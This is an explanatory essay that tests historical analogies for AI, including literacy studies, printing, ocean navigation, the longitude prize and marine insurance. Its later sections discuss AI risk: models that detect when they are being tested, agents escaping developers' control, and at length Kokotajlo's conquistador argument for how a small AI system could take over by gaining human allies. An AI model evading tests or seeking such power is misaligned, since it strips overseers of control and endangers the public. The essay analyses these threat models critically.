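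The findings on the Vai are strong evidence against the idea that learning to read transforms the mind by itself. They are weaker evidence against Goody and Watt, whose thesis was partly about what a society can do after generations of keeping and comparing texts, because the Vai used their script for a limited range of purposes and had no large body of written argument in it. Nobody assigned people to a script at random either, so those who chose to learn one may already have differed from the others. Still, anyone who argues that AI will change how people think because writing did should at least say which uses of AI will have that effect.

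### An experiment on AI and learning

The worry raised in the *Phaedrus* persists. In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a neuroscientist interviewing the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that universities already see new students who rely too heavily on ChatGPT, and fears for their critical thinking. Unlike a controlled experiment, observations like this can't show how AI affected the students, who may have differed from earlier ones in many ways.

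Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They randomly assigned whole classes to three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. One group practised with textbooks and notes only. Another could also use an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, the leading model at the time. The last group had a tutoring version, which the researchers supplied with the correct solutions and instructed to give hints rather than answers.

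Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. But on the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI. The tutor group scored about the same as those students. Many users of the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answer.

The students' impressions are especially relevant to Thamus's warning. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than the others.

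The experiment has an important weakness as a test of hints against answers, because the two chatbots also differed in accuracy. The ordinary one got the problems right only about half the time, while the tutor had the solutions in its instructions. The exam also came straight after practice, so it measured whether students had learned a new topic rather than whether they had lost an existing skill.

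Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with adults and a newer model. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

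Thamus was therefore right about one kind of use. People who let a machine do an exercise for them get less practice and learn less from it, sometimes without realising. As with the Vai scripts, the effect depends on what people do with the technology. Neither experiment shows whether the loss matters in the long run. Some skills, like mental arithmetic, become less important when a reliable tool is always at hand, but the loss matters more for skills that people need to tell whether the tool is right.

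### What printing did

Economists had trouble finding any effect of printing in figures for whole economies. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities instead. He found that those with a press by the late 1400s grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. If a city without a press grew by 10%, for example, a similar one with a press would have grown by about 16%.

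Printers went where they expected customers, so prosperous cities may have attracted presses rather than presses making cities prosperous. Dittmar addresses this by showing that the cities that got presses early had not been growing faster beforehand. He also uses a method that economists call an instrumental variable, which works roughly as follows.

1. Printing began in Mainz, in Germany, and at first only a small circle of people who had worked there knew how to do it.
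2. As they moved outwards, cities close to Mainz were likelier to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects.
3. If distance from Mainz affected later growth only through printing, then growth that follows the pattern of distance must come from the press.

Growth did follow this pattern. The third step is an assumption that no statistical test can fully confirm, since cities near Mainz could have had some other advantage that began to matter only after 1500. This is less likely because they had not grown faster before then. Dittmar suggests that the press helped merchants in particular, because printers sold handbooks on commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, and people in cities could learn from one another face to face.

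The historian Ada Palmer recounts in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, that Gutenberg, who invented the press, went bankrupt in the 1450s, as did the bank that foreclosed on him and then his apprentices. Paper was expensive, and a printer had to pay for a whole batch of books before selling any. In a 2023 article for Microsoft, Palmer writes that pocket-sized books arrived about 40 years after the first bulky Bibles, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers about 20 years after that. By 1517 London printers could reproduce Martin Luther's Ninety-Five Theses 17 days after he released them in Wittenberg.

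The book historian Sonja Drimmer objects to the usual summary of this history, that the printing press democratised knowledge. *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (Drimmer, 2025) examines the phrase word by word. If "printing" means pressing words or images onto a surface, people in Mesopotamia did that with cylinder seals thousands of years ago, and people in Asia printed with woodblocks in the 8th century. If it means Gutenberg's machine, that needed paper, roads, ships and above all customers who could already read. "Democratised" ought to mean that more people gained political representation, but instead more people could buy a product. Printers also sold a great deal of nonsense, so not everything in print was knowledge.

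This disagreement is partly about vocabulary, because many people use "democratise" to mean only "make widely available". But Drimmer is right that the phrase makes it easy to move from saying that books became cheaper to saying that readers became wiser or more powerful, without giving any evidence. Dittmar measured the populations of cities, so his result doesn't supply that evidence. It supports the narrower claim that cheap printed material helped some cities grow in a society that already had merchants, trade routes and readers. The same mistake with AI would be to infer from the number of people with access to a chatbot that they are learning more or have more say over their lives.

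### AI as a cultural technology

Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from one mind to another, as writing, printing and sound recording do. He and his co-authors argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) that language models are cultural technologies and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents.

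Their argument starts from how the models work. Developers take an enormous amount of human-written text and fit a statistical model of which words tend to follow which. The model is a compressed summary of that text, which users can put to new uses, such as turning a legal argument into plain English. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the workers who rated the model's answers in training. The chatbot seems like a person in the same way that a character in a novel does.

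Farrell and colleagues add that large societies already depend on such summaries. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into a single number. Government statistics do something similar for a population. Leaving out detail makes these summaries useful, but it can also cause harm. Central banks that watched a few key variables before 2008 paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

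The comparison yields some testable predictions. Since developers train a model to do well on average, it should be most accurate about what is common in its training data and least accurate about what is rare. Heavy use could therefore make culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues think AI could also make culture more diverse, if developers build systems in which models with different perspectives argue with one another. They also expect a conflict over money like the one between writers and publishers, who need each other even though publishers profit from getting writing cheaply. AI companies have a similar relationship with the people whose work they train on, and because there are only a few such companies, they can more easily keep most of the gains.

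In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), Palmer says that people in Silicon Valley ask her whether they have lived through six Gutenberg revolutions, ten years apart. She answers that there has been one, the computer, and that the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI are stages of it, much as pamphlets and newspapers were stages of printing. The novelist Ken Liu, interviewed with her, makes a similar point about jobs. He argues that language models could take over customer service only after companies had spent decades reducing it to scripts.

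If Palmer is right, anyone who dates the revolution from the first chatbots will blame AI for changes that started long before, and will overlook how much experience people already have with the revolution's earlier stages. But AI could be a stage of this revolution without resembling the earlier ones. Harari's book *Nexus* similarly treats AI as an extension of a revolution that began with the computer, according to a study guide by SuperSummary. He concludes, however, that this revolution is unlike printing.

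### Harari's objection

Harari, in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could write neither a new commentary on it nor a new holy book. AI can do both, and it can also make decisions, so he regards it as an agent rather than a tool. Fortune (2023) reports that he makes the same point about nuclear weapons, since a human being had to decide to bomb Hiroshima and the atom bomb could not make that decision itself.

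Harari still draws historical comparisons. At the World Economic Forum, he told the traditional story of how the Anglo-Saxons took over Britain. A British king invited them in as mercenaries to fight his enemies. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves. Harari said that leaders understand that mercenaries may have their own plans but do not think of AI this way.

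His objection rests on two claims, that AI can compose and that it can act. The first is true, but Farrell and colleagues can accept it, since they call markets a social technology even though markets produce prices that no individual chose. Producing something new doesn't show that a system has any aims.

In *Where Does All That Put AI?*, the military historian Martin van Creveld replies to Harari's claim that AI can act on its own decisions. He points out that people have kept their curiosity, cruelty, humour and love of music through the invention of writing, printing and many other things. This shows that human nature is durable, but it doesn't answer Harari's point, because none of those inventions could act on a decision of its own.

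Farrell and Shalizi give a better reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They observe that people have regularly treated markets, nations and bureaucracies as intelligent beings with good or bad intentions. None of these has intentions in any reasonable sense, but they all shape people's lives and often seem monstrous to the people they harm. The feeling that AI has a mind of its own is poor evidence that it does, because people have felt the same way about institutions such as tax offices.

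This reply works well against anyone who infers agency from fluent conversation, but less well against Harari's worry about losing control, which doesn't depend on whether AI has real intentions. A bureaucracy acts through its employees, and at each step one of them could refuse, leak a document or notice that an order makes no sense. A language model that drafts a letter is a cultural technology in the sense Farrell and colleagues describe. If a company sets up the same model as an AI agent with access to its email and bank accounts, the model can also send the letter and pay bills with no employee involved.

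Farrell and colleagues conceded in 2025 that artificial agents are possible in principle, but judged existing systems to be very far from having the relevant human abilities. They compared language models with library catalogues. That comparison now fits poorly for models that companies use as AI agents, though it still reasonably describes the many uses in which a person asks a question and reads the answer.

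### The index, the encyclopedia and the language model

The same AI system can resemble a library catalogue in one use and a hired hand in another, so asking whether AI as a whole is like printing is unlikely to produce a useful answer. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) proposes making such comparisons more exact by identifying where a technology enters human practice (the site), the principle on which it organises things there (its governing logic), and the technical mechanism by which it does so.

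The site matters because one technology can have unrelated effects in different places. The telegraph encouraged short factual reports in newspapers, while its use by traders reorganised commodity markets and helped to create modern financial speculation. The distinction between logic and mechanism also matters, because technologies that work in completely different ways, such as the card catalogue and the search engine, can follow the same logic of pointing a reader to a source.

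Qadri and colleagues apply the scheme to two sites at which people now use language models.

| Site | Older technology | Its governing logic | Language model's governing logic | Language model's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Index, card catalogue, search engine | Point the reader to a source | Infer a probable answer | Predict the next fragment of text |
| Summarising knowledge | Encyclopedia | Named people judge what to include | Favour what is typical of the training text | Compress the training text into numerical weights |

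Someone who uses an index has to go to the source, where they can easily tell whether a sentence comes from Jane Austen or an internet forum. They also compare competing results and sometimes find something useful on the next shelf. A model's answer can present a claim from a scientific journal and one from a forum in the same confident prose. Developers can have a model look up documents before it answers, which partly restores the link to the source, but the reader still sees the model's version of the documents first.

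Language models differ from encyclopedias mainly in who is responsible for the content. Readers of Diderot's *Encyclopédie* could see what its editors had chosen to include and could attack them for it. No one chooses what to include in an individual answer from a language model, which tends to reflect whatever was common in the training data. The answer may look like a consensus even if experts disagree, because the reader doesn't see which views were in the minority.

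Qadri and colleagues also separate structural consequences, which come with the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. For printing, they regard thousands of identical copies as structural and the division of the Church as contingent, because it depended on translators and on princes who protected the reformers. For language models, they regard the loss of sources as structural. They think a label or disclosure rule won't repair it and that the remedy has to change how the systems work, for example by restricting a model to searching and summarising a fixed database that others can audit.

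This distinction is useful because a regulator who mistakes one kind for the other will pick a remedy that can't work, but it is hard to apply, even to printing. The historian Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed copies often differed from one another, and that readers came to trust them because printers and booksellers worked to make them reliable. If he is right, even the uniformity of printed copies depended partly on the people who made and sold them.

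The loss of sources in AI may also be partly a matter of choice. Farrell and Shalizi note that someone with the right access to a model and its training data can trace connections from an answer to individual texts and their authors. Ordinary users can't, mostly because companies don't give them that access. Qadri and colleagues concede that the distinction is open to dispute, and ask whether these systems are inevitably opaque or whether they are opaque because of decisions not to publish training data or invest in ways to inspect them.

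A signed encyclopedia entry can't answer questions, which was Socrates' complaint about writing, but its author can. A language model will answer questions and argue for what it has produced for as long as anyone likes, but no author vouches for the claim or the argument. It may argue just as fluently for a mistake. Readers therefore still need sources they can check without the model's help, and Qadri and colleagues are right to want rules that keep such sources in place in critical services.

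## Is developing AI like exploring an unknown ocean?

AI developers don't know what their next system will be able to do, so some writers compare them with explorers at sea. Sailors eventually learned to cross oceans fairly safely, which can make the comparison sound encouraging. But they learned partly from shipwrecks, and learning from disasters works only if most of them are small enough to recover from.

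### Finding a way home

About 3,500 years ago the Lapita people, ancestors of the Polynesians, sailed east beyond the Solomon Islands and reached Tonga and Samoa within a few centuries. They had no instruments or charts. Pacific navigators traditionally steer by the rising and setting points of stars and the direction of ocean swells, and they watch for birds and clouds that indicate land.

The archaeologist Geoffrey Irwin argues in PBS's *Ask the Experts* that these sailors chose their direction for safety. The trade winds usually blow from the south-east but reverse at predictable times of year, so a crew could leave on a westerly wind, search to the east, and sail home when the trade winds returned. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, crews explored across the wind only later, when they already knew of islands where they could stop on the way back, and explored downwind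 last.

Crews also had to sail home from a new island to know exactly where it was, because they had followed an irregular course upwind to reach it. Crews who found nothing still reported that a stretch of sea was empty.

Irwin compared the dates of settlement with computer simulations and found that people had settled islands in order of how easily a crew could get home from a failed search, rather than how close the islands were. Some researchers disagree because they think the canoes could sail only downwind, and so depended on periods when westerly winds were more common. However, the first European explorers saw Polynesians sailing across the wind and even slightly into it. Lost canoes leave almost no trace, so nobody knows how many crews died.

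The Portuguese had the opposite problem as they worked their way down the coast of West Africa in the 15th century. Wind and current helped them sail south but hindered them on the way home. To return, they steered away from land, out into the Atlantic, until they met westerly winds that would take them back to Portugal. This technique was called the *volta do mar* ("return from the sea"). They extended their range over many expeditions. Gil Eanes passed Cape Bojador, in what is now Western Sahara, in 1434, but Bartolomeu Dias did not round the southern tip of Africa until 1488.

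### Latitude before longitude

Portuguese pilots could measure how far north or south they were from the height of the Pole Star, which in degrees above the horizon is roughly equal to the latitude. Near the equator the star drops out of sight, so they learned to use the height of the noon sun instead.

Longitude, the distance east or west, is harder to find than latitude because the earth turns. It turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator who knows the local time and the time at home can convert the difference into longitude. If it is noon on the ship and 3 p.m. in London, the ship is 45 degrees west of London. Sailors could work out local time from the sun, but before the 18th century no clock could keep London time accurately on a rolling ship.

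Captains therefore sailed north or south to the latitude of their destination, then due east or west until they reached it. This method was dangerous when they had to turn at a particular longitude. Dutch ships bound for Indonesia sailed east from the Cape of Good Hope and then turned north. In 1629, the *Batavia* went too far east and hit a reef off western Australia (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2014).

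### The longitude prize

In 1714 the British Parliament offered rewards for a method of finding longitude at sea. History of Parliament's *Finding latitude in longitude* (2014) gives the terms:

- £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, or 60 geographical miles
- £15,000 for two-thirds of that distance
- £20,000 for half of it

The Commissioners who ran the scheme could also spend up to £2,000 in total on trials of proposals that at least five of them thought promising. To win the top reward, an inventor had to complete a voyage to the West Indies with an error of no more than half a degree, or two minutes of clock time. Over six weeks, a clock could gain or lose just under three seconds a day and stay within that limit.

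John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, aimed to build a portable clock accurate to within three seconds a day. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, his first sea clock went to Lisbon in 1736. On the way home he correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. He spent over 20 more years on improved versions before his fourth timekeeper, a large watch called H4, went to Jamaica in 1761.

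The Commissioners decided that the Jamaica trial was not sufficient. To measure the watch's error, they had to know Jamaica's true longitude, but Ocean Navigator shows that charts and manuals of the time were wrong by 32 to 60 seconds of clock time. These errors were smaller than the two minutes the Act allowed, but too large to confirm that the watch was accurate to within a few seconds, as Harrison's supporters claimed.

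For the second trial, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne went ahead to Barbados to measure the island's longitude from the moons of Jupiter. He was also testing a rival method, and Harrison's son William accused him of a conflict of interest. The catalogue notes to the *Papers of Nevil Maskelyne* describe a compromise in which Maskelyne and his assistant observed on alternate days in front of the captain and three other witnesses. H4 was wrong by about 39 seconds, equivalent to just under ten miles.

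This was well within the limit for the top reward. But the Commissioners recommended paying £10,000 once Harrison had explained how the watch worked, and the rest, less what he had already received, only when other makers could make similar watches. Harrison thought they had changed the rules after he had won. He had some reason to think so, but the Act also required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and a single watch couldn't make a whole navy safer. He received the second half in 1773 after appealing to the king.

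Maskelyne's method used the moon as a clock. The moon moves against the stars by about its own width every hour, so a navigator could measure the angle between the moon and a known star, then look up the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur. Because the moon moves slowly, an error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the angle produces an error of nearly half a degree in longitude. On a voyage to St Helena in 1761, Maskelyne's position was still only one and a half degrees out, while dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, was out by as much as ten degrees.

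### What made ships safer

Neither method spread quickly. Only 14 masters of Navy ships took the first training in the astronomical method over two years, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Sea watches like Harrison's, which became known as chronometers, were expensive and unreliable. In 1802 only 7% of British warships had one, and few merchant ships had one before the middle of the century.

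Yet sailing became much safer in the meantime. In *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar (2021) compared reported shipwrecks with the number of voyages. On the route between Britain and the United States, the loss rate fell from 2.4% in the mid-1780s to 1.1% in the mid-1820s. They attribute the general improvement largely to better charts, manuals that ordinary captains could follow, lighthouses, and sturdier hulls with copper sheathing and iron fittings.

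Even the disaster that led to the prize had causes other than the longitude problem. In 1707 a naval fleet hit the Isles of Scilly, off south-west England, and about 2,000 men died. Kelly and colleagues point out that the navigators had not corrected for the difference between magnetic and true north, and that their charts showed the islands nine miles too far north.

The prize helped indirectly, since surveyors needed accurate longitudes to make better charts. But meeting a measurable target does not ensure safety. An AI developer could likewise meet a target for refusing dangerous requests in a standard test while most of the harm had other causes.

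### Pricing and limiting the risk

Marine insurers put a price on risks that sailors couldn't remove. For much of the 18th century, the peacetime premium for a voyage from London to Jamaica was about 2.5% of the value insured. Leaving aside costs and partial losses, an insurer charging this would break even if one ship in 40 sank. To know whether this premium was enough, insurers needed a record of many similar voyages, and *Lloyd's List*, a newspaper that reported ships' movements and accidents, helped provide one.

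That experience was useful only while conditions stayed the same. In the wars of the late 1790s, premiums to the eastern Mediterranean rose more than tenfold, and price lists sometimes gave the rate as "uncertain". The type of ship mattered too. In the 1820s the East India Company's large ships had a loss rate of 0.6% on voyages to Asia, but the rate for all British ships on the route, most of them smaller and privately owned, was 3.1%.

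Insurance also protected the owner's money rather than the sailors' lives, so a well-insured owner could profit from overloading a ship. Sailors who refused to sail could go to prison. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety* cites an inspector's report from around 1855 that nine of 12 prisoners in the jails of south-west England were sailors who had refused to board ships they considered unsafe.

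A load line is a mark on the hull that shows how deep a loaded ship may safely sit in the water. After a campaign by Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, the law made load lines compulsory in 1876 but let owners decide where to put them. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What is the Plimsoll Line*, some apparently painted theirs on the funnel. Meanwhile, surveyors for Lloyd's Register, a society that inspected and classified ships, were recording how deep vessels sat in various ports. The society used these records to draw up tables for every type of vessel. The law did not fix the line's position until 1890, 54 years after Parliament appointed a committee to investigate the growing number of shipwrecks.

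Insurers therefore needed to count past losses. Regulators could introduce the load line only after enough people had died to overcome resistance to regulation, and they also needed data on how owners normally loaded their ships.

### Judging reports from a new world

Europeans who heard about the Americas around 1500 had no such records. Douthat compares them with people trying to make sense of AI in February 2026. The Europeans knew that explorers had found something, but they had to judge its importance from the reports of adventurers who had good reason to exaggerate because they wanted money for the next voyage.

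Douthat compares three views of AI to what Europeans might have believed about the Americas. People who think AI will matter about as much as the internet are like those who expected some profitable islands. Those who compare it to the Industrial Revolution are like those who expected whole continents, where empires would rise and fall. Those who expect AI to end history as we know it, for better or worse, are like seekers of the Fountain of Youth. The second view turned out to be right about the Americas, but he stresses that nobody could have been certain of this in 1500, and that it may not be right for AI.

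The comparison helps separate whether a discovery is real from how much it will matter. Columbus had found land, although he was wrong about where he was. Similarly, an impressive AI demonstration shows that a system can do something, but not that it will transform the economy. Douthat is also right to be wary of witnesses who have a stake in what they report. They may still be telling the truth, so it makes more sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on them than to assume the opposite of what they claim.

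Such evidence is much easier to get now. Few Europeans in 1500 could sail west to check, whereas anyone can try a publicly released AI model. Outside organizations such as the UK government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR also run their own tests, sometimes before a model is released. Douthat's comparison therefore fits claims about future or unreleased systems better than claims about what released models can do.

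But outside testing has some of the same problems as the longitude trials. Testers need a reliable standard to measure against, as the Commissioners did in Jamaica. They also need independence, but they usually rely on the company for early access. No test of today's models can settle Douthat's main question of how much AI will eventually change.

### Where the comparison breaks

The strongest reason for optimism in the history of sailing is that people learned through repeated trials with limited losses. Suppose each voyage has a 3% chance of disaster. If 100 ships sail separately, about three will sink, and the other 97 crews can learn from what happened. But if any one disaster would destroy the whole fleet, the chance of getting through 100 voyages is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn only in the first case, even though the risk per voyage is the same.

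A shipwreck harmed mainly those on board, including the captives on slaving voyages. Successful voyages could do far more harm, because conquest and epidemics followed contact. Fleischer (2025), in *The Age of Discovery, seen from Seville*, therefore compares people today with the indigenous populations rather than with the explorers. After a failed voyage, other crews could try again with a better chart, and rulers could call off the whole enterprise, as Ming China did in the 15th century.

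The ocean didn't respond to exploration. A reef stays where it is after a surveyor charts it, but criminals who misuse AI can change their methods when a developer blocks one. An AI system may also behave differently during a test, and researchers have found that some models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

AI developers could reply that they proceed in steps too. They can test a model internally, give a few outsiders access, then release it more widely and fix the problems that users find. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it, which is a little like exploring where the wind will bring you home. This is a good reply for many risks, but a company can't withdraw a model once it has let others copy it. Each model is also partly new, and the losses on the Asian route show how poorly experience with one kind of ship can carry over to another.

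Testing is least effective at ruling out rare disasters. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. That may be tolerable if the failures are spelling mistakes, but not if each one could kill thousands of people.

| AI risk | Are losses limited? | Can people learn from repeated cases? | Fit with the voyage pattern |
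|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in routine office work | Usually | Yes, if someone checks the work | Good |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Usually, though bystanders are at risk | Yes | Good |
| Fraud using AI | Usually, in each case | Yes, but criminals adapt | Partial |
| A hidden flaw in a model that many firms use | No, many firms could fail at once | Only if the flaw shows up early | Poor |
| Help with making a pandemic pathogen | No | No, since one case could be a catastrophe | Very poor |
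| An AI agent that escapes its developers' control | Perhaps not | Only if early attempts are weak and visible | Poor |

Developers can sometimes make a risk fit the pattern better by studying it where failure does little damage and they can repeat the test. For example, they can give an AI agent fake accounts on an isolated network and see whether it tries to evade control. But this limits the losses only if the isolation works, and a more capable agent may be better at escaping.

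## What do the maritime conquests show about small advantages and distant agents?

Some crews who reached new coasts in the 16th century conquered the people living there, and writers on AI draw two warnings from this. One is that a newcomer with few resources and a modest advantage can take over a much larger society. The other is that people can lose control of agents they send far away. Hernán Cortés is an example of both. He set out for Mexico with a few hundred men, defied the governor who had sent him, and brought down the Aztec empire.

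### The conquistador argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo makes the case for the first warning in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was responding to a view he had heard from several people, including the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he summarizes it, taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined. A rogue AI system would start with almost none, so it would have to grow much faster than everyone else for a while. People who held this view thought that unlikely, because they expected rapid AI progress to happen in many places at once.

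Kokotajlo replies with three conquerors who also started with very little.

| | Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | Francisco Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | 500–600 men at first | 168 men at first | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Technical lead | Steel, horses, guns, boats with cannon | Steel, horses, guns | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon |
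| Local help | Tens of thousands of warriors | Factions in an Inca civil war | Some local rulers and troops |
| Epidemic | Began during the war | Began before he arrived | Played no part |
| What he took | The Aztec empire | The Inca empire, after decades of resistance | Strategic ports |

Kokotajlo took his numbers from Wikipedia, but historians give similar ones. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter, puts Cortés's force at 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, compared with Kokotajlo's figures of about 500 men and 13 horses. The historian James Lockhart identified 168 men who were with Pizarro at Cajamarca, the town where they captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa.

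Kokotajlo infers from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it is only somewhat better in technology and cunning, knows little about the place, and is divided by infighting. An AI system might therefore need no greater lead over people than the conquistadors had over their opponents. It might not need new physical technology either, if it had better software for flying drones, breaking into computers and producing propaganda. He claims only that the three cases make a takeover by a small AI system less implausible.

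### Weapons, ships and experience

The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, while Aztec warriors fought with obsidian blades. These helped the Spaniards a great deal but did not make them invincible. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards were also nearly annihilated several times. In Peru, an Inca army later wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

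The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that Europeans had much of a military lead. He argues in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) that the tactics and organisation that transformed war within Europe were absent from expeditions overseas. Before the Industrial Revolution, he thinks, Europeans expanded by winning local allies and above all by deferring to powerful states elsewhere. He extends the argument in his book *Empires of the Weak*. According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, he thinks Europeans were supreme at sea because Asian and African states cared mainly about land and left the sea to others. On land, according to a Times Higher Education review of the book, Europeans lost more often than they won against the Ottoman Empire. Sharman's case is weaker for the late 18th century, when the British could back their wars in India with a powerful navy and more revenue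 than any Indian rival.

If Sharman is right, Kokotajlo's premise of a small technical lead looks stronger, but Albuquerque becomes a much weaker example. Albuquerque took ports rather than an empire, and Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*, a review of recent research, reports that whatever military advantage the Portuguese had in western India did not let them control large territories. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan to take the region's strategic ports by 1513, but that year he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) does credit the Portuguese with superior technology when they reached India in 1498. A fleet could also choose which port to attack, and leave if the attack failed.

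Ships may have mattered even more in Mexico. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and held perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 people. Gardiner explains in *The Aztec Empire*, a paper in a student history journal, that the city imported much of its food and that the lake water was unsafe to drink. The Spaniards built 13 boats, armed them with cannon and used them to help their allies cut the city off. A modest lead can be decisive when it affects something the other side cannot do without. This suggests that an AI system's overall superiority may matter less than whether it is better than its opponents at attacking something essential, such as the computer networks that run power and payments.

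Kokotajlo's favoured explanation for the conquests, besides technology, is the cunning the Spaniards had gained from experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. The Spaniards had spent more than two decades subduing Caribbean islands, and Pizarro copied Cortés by taking an emperor hostage. The Incas apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. AI systems could gain similar experience from the records they are trained on. But people can read about Pizarro too, and unlike the Incas, they can examine AI systems in advance.

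### Whose conquest was it?

The usual story of Cortés leaves out most of the people who fought on his side. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. A Publishers Weekly review of the book describes the conquest he presents as "in many respects a civil war between natives".

The people of Tlaxcala, a state east of Tenochtitlan, had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo writes on OUPblog that they first fought the Spaniards, then joined them and provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the final assault in 1521 involved about 1,000 Spaniards, 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, and 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two sides were roughly the same size, and Spaniards made up only about 1%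 of the attacking force.

Gardiner argues that the Aztecs' way of ruling made them vulnerable to the Spanish. They kept local rulers in place and relied on a reputation for overwhelming force, which took fewer resources than stationing troops everywhere. This worked as long as nobody could imagine the Aztecs losing, but it gave their subjects little reason to stay loyal once Spanish weapons and disease made defeat look possible.

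The history of the allies changes Kokotajlo's conclusion more than it refutes it. Cortés began with less power than the Aztecs, but by the end his coalition needed roughly as much as they had, and local people supplied nearly all of it for their own reasons. Kokotajlo largely accepts this, and in his talk he calls military takeover a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. He suggests that an AI takeover might look more like a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers, than a war between humans and robots. If so, a takeover depends on whether people who think they are using an AI system against their rivals can still do without it later.

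Tlaxcala's leaders had reasonable grounds for the alliance. Carballo explains that a victorious city in their world normally demanded taxes and recognition but left its subjects' politics and religion alone. Spain was starting to impose direct control instead. The Tlaxcaltecs won some autonomy for the rest of the 16th century, but many others did not. Tlaxcala's leaders also could not have known how many more Spaniards would come. People who bargain with an AI system could make the same mistake if they judge it by its present resources, because its operators can add copies much faster than Spain could send ships.

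Taking over the world is also much harder than conquering an empire. No distant power could help the Aztecs, because none knew about the war until it was nearly over. If an AI system gained control of one country, other countries could see what had happened and might join forces against it.

### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. People there had no immunity to smallpox and other illnesses from across the Atlantic, and epidemics devastated their states. One had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that helped Pizarro. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to such diseases and Europeans conquered little territory until the late 19th century.

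Kokotajlo gave two main answers. The first was that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. The second was that even if disease had cut the American empires' strength by 90%, a force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this arithmetic was misleading. He replied that a society keeps less than a tenth of its strength when nine in ten of its people die, because nobody is left to run it properly.

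Kokotajlo then qualified his conclusion with the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew this caveat, saying that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct.

The order of events in Mexico only partly supports him. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala and took the Aztec emperor hostage in 1519, before smallpox arrived. But the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in the summer of 1520, with heavy Spanish losses, before the epidemic reached the city. He won the siege only after it had. Smallpox also killed many of his allies, and he might have won without it. Still, Kokotajlo should have kept the caveat, especially for Peru, where both the epidemic and the civil war came before Pizarro.

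The 90% figure covers the century after 1492 and includes many deaths that came long after Cortés and Pizarro had won. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the population of the Americas fell by about 90% over that period, from 60.5 million to around 6 million. The paper attributes most of the deaths to repeated epidemics, with war, enslavement and hunger adding to the toll.

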